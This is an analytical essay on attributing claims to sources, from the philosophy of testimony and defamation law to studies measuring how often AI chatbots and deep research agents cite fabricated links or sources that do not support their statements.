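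Elizabeth Fricker had made a similar argument about what speakers only imply. In Peet's illustration, a stranger tells a driver who is low on fuel that there is a gas station around the corner. If the station is closed, the stranger can say she was only suggesting a place to try. Fricker thinks speakers can't disclaim explicit statements in this way. Peet's beer example suggests that they sometimes can, because hearers also need context to work out what "every beer" covers.

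Sally needs someone who will answer the challenge. Even if the host did commit himself to all the beer being in the fridge, and then got away with lying about having done so, that commitment wouldn't help her much. Peet also accepts that deniability comes in degrees and that speakers usually don't have it. In many settings, words have a standard meaning that leaves little room for a believable denial.

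A manufacturer can more easily disown an interpretation of a leaflet that reads "Take care with alcohol" than of one that reads "Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine". If Ben turns the vaguer warning into "even one glass is dangerous", he has to defend that reading himself. Quoting the leaflet wouldn't remove the ambiguity, but it would let Carol see how much Ben had added. Similarly, the further a chatbot's rewording departs from the original page, the more easily the page's author can disown it.

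### Repeating a libel

Defamation law often prevents people from escaping responsibility by naming a source. Under the English repetition rule, someone who repeats a damaging allegation is generally in the same position as someone who makes it. Lady Justice Arden, in *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2008), explains that the rule protects people's reputations, and quotes Lord Reid's remark that repeating a libel is "just as bad as making the statement directly". Defendants who want to show that the allegation was true must prove the allegation itself. Proof that somebody made it is not enough, as Press Gazette's *Second-hand allegations and the defence of justification* (2004) reminded journalists.

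Hong Kong and South Africa have similar rules. CLIC's *If the defamatory words were neither written by me*, a guide to Hong Kong law, warns that merely quoting someone counts as publication and that each repetition is a new publication. Fagan, in *On making, reporting, and repeating defamatory statements*, distinguishes making a defamatory statement from reporting one, but notes that generally neither defendant can escape liability by pointing out that someone else said it before.

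American law has a version of the rule too. In an example from The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, Don writes, "Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery." Teresa did allege this, but the allegation is false. Paul can often sue Don, even if Don adds that Paul denies it or that Teresa has a reason to lie. Don has some protection if he wasn't at fault. If Paul is a public figure, for instance, Don is liable only if he knew the allegation was false or seriously doubted it.

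I don't think the rule shows that a report commits the speaker to the claim, because the law is mainly concerned with harm, and a false accusation can ruin Paul whether or not Don endorses it.

The exceptions fit this explanation, since several protect people who repeat an allegation when the public or the hearer has good reason to know that someone made it.

For example, a reporter who repeats an allegation made in a legislature doesn't have to prove it, but still has to report it fairly and accurately. In *Curistan*, a newspaper article combined an MP's allegations in Parliament with the paper's own investigation. The trial judge held that the passages about the speech were privileged, partly because readers could tell them apart from the paper's own findings. American law gives similar protection to substantially accurate reports of trials and other official proceedings.

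Some American courts go further and protect neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible organisation makes against a public figure. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, most courts that have considered this privilege have rejected it, and the Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* finds that only a few jurisdictions accept it. The law also makes an exception for private warnings, where it distinguishes reporting a rumor from endorsing it. A parent may tell a daughter about a rumor that her fiancé is an embezzler, even without believing it, as long as the parent presents it only as a rumor.

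Section 230, a federal statute, creates a broader exception by protecting people who pass on other people's content online. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had forwarded someone else's accusations, although the court found the implications disturbing. Defamation suits over chatbots' answers also raise the question of whose content an answer is.

English courts don't apply the repetition rule mechanically either. Foubister (2017) reports in *Brown v Bower* that judges weigh it alongside other considerations when deciding what a publication means.

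### Experts who rely on someone else's word

Sometimes people expect a speaker to have looked into the matter personally. In *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge* (2011), Jennifer Lackey defends this expectation for experts. In her best-known example, Matilda, an experienced cancer doctor, is away when a patient's scans arrive. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient, Derek, that he has pancreatic cancer.

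Lackey accepts that Matilda knows this. But her knowledge is second-hand, because it comes entirely from Nancy, and isolated, because she knows almost nothing else relevant to the diagnosis. Lackey argues that Matilda therefore shouldn't flatly assert it, since a cancer doctor ought to be able to explain or justify a diagnosis at least partly. Goldberg's account of buck-passing suggests a similar conclusion. Peet quotes him as saying that hearers may pass the buck after exhausting their own "justificatory resources", and an expert can be expected to have more of these than Ben has.

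Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject Lackey's rule, mainly because science couldn't function under it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, gave the public a lot of information that others had analysed. He was speaking as an expert, and nobody criticised him for not doing the analysis himself. A blood specialist likewise does nothing wrong by passing on a routine laboratory result.

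They also argue that the rule has absurd consequences. It seems to allow Matilda to tell Derek "Nancy knows you have cancer" but not "you have cancer", although the second follows from the first. Lackey might reply that Matilda should say only what Nancy told her. That would avoid the contradiction, because "Nancy says", unlike "Nancy knows", doesn't imply that the diagnosis is true. But it would be a strange way to speak to a patient when Matilda has no doubt that Nancy is right.

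Bird and Hills think the real duty comes from what the audience has been led to expect. They compare two experts who tell a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, each relying on colleagues. One is a NASA manager whom the committee called to explain the disaster but who neglected to look into it. The other is an engineer who mentions Challenger in passing while testifying about the seals in a proposed nuclear plant. The committee could fairly feel cheated by the manager but not by the engineer.

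This explanation fits the examples better than a rule for all experts. It also suggests what might be wrong in Matilda's case. Derek has come for her judgment, and because she doesn't mention Nancy, he will assume he has received it. If she said that Nancy had read the scans and made the diagnosis, he would know whom to question, and could ask Matilda to look at the scans herself. Lawyers have less freedom to delegate like this, because a lawyer who files a document in court has a professional duty to check the cases it cites.

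## Citations to sources that do not exist

Checking any citation has to start with whether the source exists. Suppose Carol asks for Anna's phone number, and Ben has to admit that he made Anna up. Ben still has to answer Carol's doubt about the sleeping tablet, because he never passed the burden of proof to anyone. He also falsely told Carol that Anna had said something, so he is worse off than if he had named no source.

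Invented references often include the names of real people. Suppose Ben cites a nonexistent paper on the tablet and attributes it to a real, well-known pharmacologist. If Carol writes to her, the pharmacologist will reply that she wrote no such paper, and she owes Carol no defense of the claim. *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication* (Blechinger, 2026) adopts the sociologist Robert K. Merton's idea that a reference leads readers to work they may not know and gives its author credit. Ben's reference doesn't lead Carol to any work, and it credits the pharmacologist with a paper she didn't write.

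Web addresses complicate this a little, because a chatbot could name the manufacturer's real leaflet but give an address that never existed. Only the link would be fabricated, since the user could still look for the leaflet by name and the manufacturer would still be responsible for its contents. But if the answer gave only the link, the user would have nothing to look for. A link to a page that has since been removed is different, because someone did publish the page and an archive may have kept a copy.

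### Fabricated links and dead links

Rao and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, with existing answers from 23 systems, of which they analysed ten. They report 53,090 DRBench links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure presumably includes other systems. For the second set, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by experts in 32 fields. The models' answers contained 168,021 links.

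Software requested the page at each link. It counted the link as dead if the site failed to respond or returned an error, unless the error meant the site was blocking access, as academic publishers often do with automated visitors. It then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy from any date showed that the page had once existed. Rao and colleagues classified the link as fabricated if the archive had no copy. Their results for DRBench follow.

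| System | Links | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
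| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Roughly 5 to 18 percent of the links were dead, and 3 to 13 percent were apparently fabricated. Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, fabricated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models that simply answer with the help of a search. This difference reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general. Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the links in the deep research group, and OpenAI's agent did better than every ordinary search model except the two Claude models. Google's agent also cited the most, averaging 113 links per task. At its fabrication rate, that is about fifteen invented links per report.

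The four GPT-4 models in the table had about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of the linked pages. A system that takes its links from the web should sometimes cite a page that has since disappeared, as the Claude models and OpenAI's agent did. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that the GPT-4 models wrote addresses without basing them on search results.

On ExpertQA, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in medicine. These figures include pages that once existed, so they don't show that models invent more sources in theology than in business. Medical sites often move or remove pages when guidance changes. Rao and colleagues took the ExpertQA links from the data that the search tools returned, so most of them were probably not invented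 by the model.

### Gaps in the archive

Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, partly because they set aside links whose status was unclear. When they opened 600 of these links in an automated browser, 11 percent were dead. They therefore probably undercounted dead links, but they may not have undercounted fabricated ones. The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, so if a clinic deletes a page that nobody archived, the test will classify a link to it as fabricated. This error, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, makes the fabrication rate look higher than it is.

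Some later data indicate roughly how large the error can be. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the search results. They ran a similar test, counting only links for which the site reported that the page didn't exist. The logs let them separate links returned by a search tool from those the model supplied itself.

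Of the ChatGPT links that came from search results, 2.0 percent failed the test, compared with 1.0 percent of the other ChatGPT links. A model can't have invented an address that the search tool gave it, so most of the failures in the first group were presumably real pages that vanished before anyone archived them. Some of the conversations were years old, which gave pages more time to vanish. Age is less likely to explain the failures that Amani and colleagues found when they themselves put 1,000 questions to newer models. All 6,790 links that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited came from its search results, and 1.8 percent still failed.

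An error of that size could account for more than half of the 3 percent that Rao and colleagues found for the two Claude models, but only a small part of the 13 percent for Google's deep research agent. The error also varies, since only about 0.1 percent of links from search results failed for Grok 4.3.

### How a system that searches can invent a link

A model with a search tool may not use it, and any address it then gives comes from memory. Even after a search, a model that writes its own links can produce an address that wasn't in the results. Web addresses follow patterns, so a plausible one is easy to produce. A model that has just read several pages on a manufacturer's website, each with a medicine's name in its address, could guess the address of the sleeping tablet's leaflet by putting the tablet's name in the same place. If the manufacturer keeps the leaflet somewhere else, the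 link won't work. Rao and colleagues hypothesize that deep research agents blend addresses in roughly this way, and that errors build up over many rounds of searching.

Limiting a system's links to pages it has opened prevents invented addresses, because an address that never existed cannot be opened. Checking links against the search results protects slightly less, since a search index can include pages that disappeared after it was compiled. OpenAI's early research system WebGPT collected its references only from pages it had visited, so it could not invent an address.

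Commercial systems seem to have moved in this direction. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, 92.7 percent of the links that GPT-4o cited came from its search results. The share rose to 98.5 percent for GPT-5 and 99.9 percent for GPT-5.2, though it was 97.5 percent for the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length before answering.

Strictly limiting citations to search results would have removed far more good links than bad ones. Of the 8,930 links that ChatGPT supplied without having found them in a search, 7,930 worked and only 87 appeared to be fabricated. Many of them led to Wikipedia. A system could avoid most of that loss by opening each remembered page before citing it.

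### Checking links before the user sees them

Letting models check their links is a more flexible remedy. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line tool that sorts links into live, dead, probably fabricated and unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 ExpertQA questions so that the models could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing. The share of dead links, including fabricated ones, fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

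These results are impressive for such a simple tool, but some questions remain. Elsewhere, the paper counts 1.8 percent of the links GPT-5.1 proposed as probably fabricated, a figure that may differ because it includes links the model later dropped. The status of 10 to 20 percent of links remained unknown, mostly because sites blocked the software. The tool also helps only if the model acts on the result. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool and then proposed the same bad links again, and 48 of its fabricated links survived as many as 14 rounds of correction.

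A working link shows only that a page exists at the address. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, while 19.2 percent of the links from the open model Llama 4 Maverick failed. But as GPT-5.4 made more searches for each answer, the share of its claims that passed a fact check fell from 79 to 17 percent, while more than 92 percent of its links still worked and a similar share led to relevant pages.

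Link checking might even make some errors harder to notice. A dead link at least shows the user that something is wrong. If the model replaces it with a live page on the same subject that doesn't support the claim, the user loses that warning.

### From ChatGPT in 2023 to the models of late 2026

Concern about invented references began with chatbots that had no search tool. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. The fabricated references typically combined a real journal's name with the title of a nonexistent article. Language models learn to predict likely text, which can include references to sources that don't exist.

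The best current models almost never invent citations in at least one field, Thai law. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on legal questions and counted citations to laws or sections that don't exist. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692, and Claude Fable 5.1 none of 6,157. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2 percent. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented few or no citations, but several small models that seldom or never used the tool still invented around a fifth of theirs.

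Statutes are an easy case, though. There are relatively few of them, and their sections are numbered in order, so a wrong guess within a long code will usually match a section that exists. The citation then counts as a real source, regardless of the section's content. Scientific papers are harder to cite because a slightly wrong title doesn't match any paper.

The evidence on open models is less encouraging. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from 2025 and 2026, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, on research mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited far more. They also produced more fabricated references per answer in all four comparisons, and several times more in three, even where the proportion of fabricated references hadn't risen. A possible explanation is that developers now train models to search and cite, and the models keep citing when the search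 tool is missing. This is only a conjecture, but it would mean that training a model to cite documents can also teach it to produce citations when it has no documents to cite.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier test of ten commercial models. When the user hadn't asked for a formal reference, none of 3,030 answers contained one, so all the fabricated references came after a request to cite. The researchers also found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for references overall, because different models rarely fabricate the same reference.

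### Invented references in scientific papers

A researcher who copies an invented reference into a paper becomes responsible for it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. They searched scholarly databases for each cited title. Some titles had always failed to match, because of formatting errors or obscure publications, but the failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline, which the link test lacks, and counted only the excess as fabricated.

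By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Most were spread across many papers with a few in each, which suggests that authors accepted some AI-generated references without checking them. Fabricated references were also more common in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI.

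Another team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, searched PubMed Central for individual cases. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published since 2023, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the proportion of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

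The two studies agree on the direction but not the scale. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 works out to roughly 14 fabricated references per 100 biomedical papers. Topaz's figure for early 2026, which 林 (2026) reports from an interview with him in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, is about 0.6 per 100. The gap must be partly because Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed number, which many invented ones presumably lack. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated how many of its finds were correct but not how many cases it had missed. The larger estimate could be too high if some other source of failed matches has grown since 2022.

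Careless checking can produce much worse errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17 percent in surveys of research on language models. Redoing the work from the papers' source files gave a rate of about 0.14 percent. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that manual checks of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers confirmed only 30 as fabricated. Even so, the number of fabricated references at SIGCSE, the field's main conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

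Computer science conferences have had similar trouble. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that cited nonexistent sources, half of them from a single conference in late 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one fabricated citation in 60 of 300 sampled submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses references from 647 submissions that ICLR rejected without review after its chairs flagged fabricated citations.

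Ordinary review catches fewer fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. Topaz became interested in the problem after an editor questioned a reference in one of his commentaries. A chatbot he had used to polish the text had inserted a citation to a nonexistent paper, and he had missed it despite checking the references.

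An author with real sources can still publish fabricated citations. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to format as references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references were untraceable. The authors may well have read and relied on the papers behind those numbers, but readers had no way to find them. Under the journal's rules, the authors were responsible for the software's output.

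Invented references can also spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. If twenty papers copy the same invented reference, a reader who looks it up may find an entry with a title, an author and twenty citations, even though nobody has vouched for the source.

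## Citations to real sources that do not say what is claimed

Suppose Ben tells Carol that drinking one glass of wine with a sleeping tablet doubles the risk of a fall, and cites the manufacturer's leaflet. Carol has the leaflet, which warns against alcohol but doesn't mention falls. The manufacturer can fairly refuse to defend a figure it never published, so Ben still owes Carol a reason to believe it.

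An invented leaflet would have been easier to catch, because Carol has to read a real one to the end to be sure the figure isn't there. Many readers would stop at the warning about alcohol and assume Ben was right.

Ben's citation is an unsupported one, meaning that the source is real but doesn't contain what he attributes to it. The leaflet could also have mentioned a smaller risk, or reported a trial in which people who drank one glass fell no more often than anyone else. In that last case the manufacturer would side with Carol rather than just decline to defend Ben.

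### Citation recall and citation precision

In 2023 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard for support called attribution to identified sources. Roughly, a statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader of the source would accept it with "according to this source" in front. The statement doesn't have to be true or to have come from that source, which is why Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call support necessary but not sufficient for an accurate citation.

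Researchers usually measure support with two rates. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Imagine that a chatbot makes five statements about the tablet:

| Statement | Citations | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet is unsafe with alcohol. | Leaflet | 1 of 1 |
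| It takes about half an hour to work. | Leaflet, pharmacy website | 2 of 2 |
| Nobody should take it for more than four weeks. | Leaflet | 1 of 1 |
| One glass of wine doubles the risk of a fall. | Leaflet, news article | 0 of 2 |
| Most people sleep better from the first night. | None | None |

The citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67 percent.

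The last statement lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, because it has no citation to judge. If the chatbot dropped both citations from the statement about falls, its precision would rise to 100 percent while its recall stayed at 60 percent. A system can therefore improve its precision just by citing less. Someone who opens a single link depends on precision, but someone who repeats the whole answer to a friend and expects a source for each part depends on recall.

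Sentences that make two claims complicate the count. If the chatbot writes that the tablet works within half an hour and is unsafe with alcohol, the pharmacy website might support only the first claim and the leaflet only the second, but together they support the whole sentence. A strict measure of precision would reject both citations. That seems unfair, so some researchers accept citations that each give partial support if together they support the whole sentence.

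### Search engines, medical answers and news

In an influential early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had human judges check answers from four generative search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The models behind those engines are long out of date, so the figures are too. Researchers still measure the completeness of citations separately from their correctness, and *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) connects this practice with the audit.

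In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether cited sources support models' answers to medical questions. They put 800 questions to seven models. Software split the answers into statements, and a language model checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Doctors independently assessed some of the results. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers contained something their sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

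Those last two numbers suggest that the failures came in clusters. If each statement had an independent 30 percent chance of lacking support, fewer than 3 percent of answers with ten statements would be fully supported. About half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so others must have been much worse than average. A user therefore can't treat 30 percent as the risk in any particular answer.

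Users couldn't tell from a working link whether the source supported the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, draws this lesson from SourceCheckup and adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the user's purpose. For example, an old leaflet might fully support a dosage that doctors have since abandoned.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest study of AI assistants' answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for both Copilot and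 Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18 percent.

The 31 percent includes answers with no sources and answers with attributions nobody could verify, as well as answers with unsupported citations, so it isn't a rate of unsupported citations alone. For example, 42 percent of Gemini's answers didn't link to any specific page. The study's design may also have raised the figure, because the journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often responded with a phrase like "according to RTVE" while linking to another outlet or to nothing. The EBU and BBC think the request may have prompted these phrases, so people who ask about the news without such a request may see fewer of them.

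In some individual cases, the cited source plainly did not support the claim. Asked about China's exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer with two sources, neither of which contained many of its numbers. Perplexity said the German news program *Tagesschau* had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page did not. Perplexity also found nothing on the website of a broadcaster in Georgia about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called references like these "ceremonial citations".

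A viewer who doubted Perplexity's answer about Musk would have had to ask a broadcaster that hadn't covered the matter. Errors like this can harm the source as well as the user. In a BBC survey, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

The assistants had improved somewhat. An earlier BBC study found significant problems of some kind in 51 percent of answers, and the BBC's part of the later study found them in 37 percent. Nieman Lab reported that in the earlier study, 13 percent of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the cited article.

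There seems to have been no full follow-up in 2026. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but it was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A newer audit of six chatbots, described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), measured how accurately they answered questions about the news, but an accurate answer can still cite the wrong article.

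### Deep research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* has some of the most detailed results on whether the pages cited in deep research reports support the sentences that cite them. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software fetched the cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence citing it. A citation failed the support test if the page contradicted the sentence, lacked the claim, or left the matter uncertain. The results for the eleven proprietary models were as follows.

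| Model | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% |
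| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the sentence that cited it slightly less than half of the time. Most of the pages that did not were like Ben's leaflet, which is about the right tablet and even discusses alcohol.

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. The amount of searching may matter more than the model's age. GPT-5.4's score collapsed as it searched more, and was already down to 46 percent with a limit of ten searches or other tool calls. Opus 4.6's score fell more slowly, from 80 percent with two calls to 58 percent with 150.

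The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many pages to combine. That is plausible, but an agent that searches for longer may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The paper describes 130 questions, but each model seems to have answered only 30 in the main comparison, because the share of questions for which each produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

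Other audits also find large gaps. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites results from a test called DeepTRACE, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across deep research systems. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), agents running on three Chinese models tackled unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all of their citations led to real papers or trial records, except those from GLM-5.1, which often invented trial numbers. An automated judge examined the 4,649 real citations and found that 37 percent of the sources supported the claim, 47 percent partly supported it, and 16 percent didn't support it. The researchers found no sign that unsupportive sources were more common in answers that were otherwise poorly grounded, so a reader couldn't easily have spotted them from the rest of the answer.

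No published audit seems to have measured how often the sources cited by the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models support the claims they are cited for. Some of these models almost never invented a section of Thai law, but that result concerns only whether the sections existed. A test from August 2026 gives some reason not to assume that models have improved as much at citing sources that support their claims as at citing sources that exist. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, deep research agents looked for papers that measured how strongly the muscle protein troponin binds calcium. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no citations, but when the agents had to report the values and experimental conditions from the papers, the best of them, Opus 4.8, was right only 40 percent of the time.

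That score isn't a rate of support and shouldn't be compared with the figures in the table. The agents also had to find the right papers, and even the best one missed about half of those experts had collected. But an agent that cites only real papers can still describe them poorly.

### Why the rates differ

DeepResearch Bench, the set of research tasks Rao and colleagues used to test links, includes its own citation test. They report that deep research systems score between 78 and 94 percent on it, and that the best system on another benchmark, DRACO, reaches 65 percent for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* took some of its questions from DeepResearch Bench, but its highest score was 77 percent. It tested different systems and used different scoring rules.

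The measured rate of support depends heavily on how much text a judge assesses at once. Suppose a sentence claims that a tablet is unsafe with alcohol, causes drowsiness and went on sale in 1998, and the cited leaflet contains everything except the date. A judge who assesses whole sentences will record one failure, one who assesses each claim will record two successes and one failure, and one who assesses whole answers will fail the entire answer. SourceCheckup's results for GPT-4o show the same effect, since the cited sources supported about 70 percent of its statements but fully supported only about half of its answers.

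Auditors also have to decide which sentences a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but sometimes the earlier sentences are introductory remarks or the model's own conclusions. If a model writes three sentences of general advice and then cites the leaflet for a warning, this rule may count all three as unsupported, even though the model never attributed them to the manufacturer. Applying the citation only to the last sentence would raise precision but lower recall, because more statements would be left without a citation.

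How partial support is counted can change a result even more. In *OpenBioRQ*, the rate of support is 37 percent if partial support counts as failure and 84 percent if it counts as success. For deferral, I think the stricter count is usually right, because a model can defer to a source only for the part of the claim that the source makes. A user who only wants further reading may reasonably be more lenient.

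Studies even disagree about what counts as the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of deep research agents that divide the work among several models, annotators compared the final report with the research notes and source list that the other models prepared. This is a good way to find which part of the system made a mistake, but if one model misread the leaflet and another copied its notes faithfully, the sentence could pass even though the manufacturer never made the claim.

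Auditors who compare citations with the original source need to read all of it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the beginning of a passage inflates the measured rate of unsupported citations severalfold. The software in *Cited but Not Verified* cut pages off after 5,000 characters when judging whether they were on topic. The paper doesn't make clear whether the software did the same when judging support. If it did, the paper could greatly overstate how many citations are unsupported.

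Missing pages can cause the opposite error. Rao and colleagues explain that fabricated links can make support scores too high. Suppose an agent gives 100 citations, of which 13 are dead links and 70 lead to pages that support the claim. An audit that leaves out the dead links will report support for about 80 percent of the citations (70 of 87), although the user could rely on only 70 of the 100.

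### How far to trust automatic judges

Most recent audits use software to decide whether a source supports a statement, because tens of thousands of pages are too many for people to check by hand. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether a scoring program that works well on one set of answers also works on others. They compared eight such programs with 1,610 human judgments from AttributionBench, which combines four collections of generated answers.

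They scored each method by how well it ranks statements. The score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen statement that people consider supported higher than one that they don't. Perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Three of the methods scored as follows.

| Scorer | Short claims | Long answers | Search engine answers | Experts' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
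| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, was the best of the eight on short claims but little better than chance on long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, showed the opposite pattern. MiniCheck, which was trained specifically to compare claims with documents, was more consistent but wasn't the best on any of the four collections.

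The entailment model failed on a collection of long answers whose sources were passages of about 320 words, but it again performed best on another collection of long answers, whose sources were short quotations. Long answers alone therefore don't explain the failure. Ding and colleagues consider source length a possible cause but couldn't establish it.

Ding and colleagues also could not find a safe default scorer by averaging results across collections. When they chose the scorer with the best average on three collections and used it on the fourth, it fell short of the best scorer there by 0.17 on average. So an auditor who picks a scorer because it did well in someone else's study may end up with one that hardly works. Ding and colleagues recommend having people judge a sample of the answers being audited and choosing the scorer whose scores best match their judgments.

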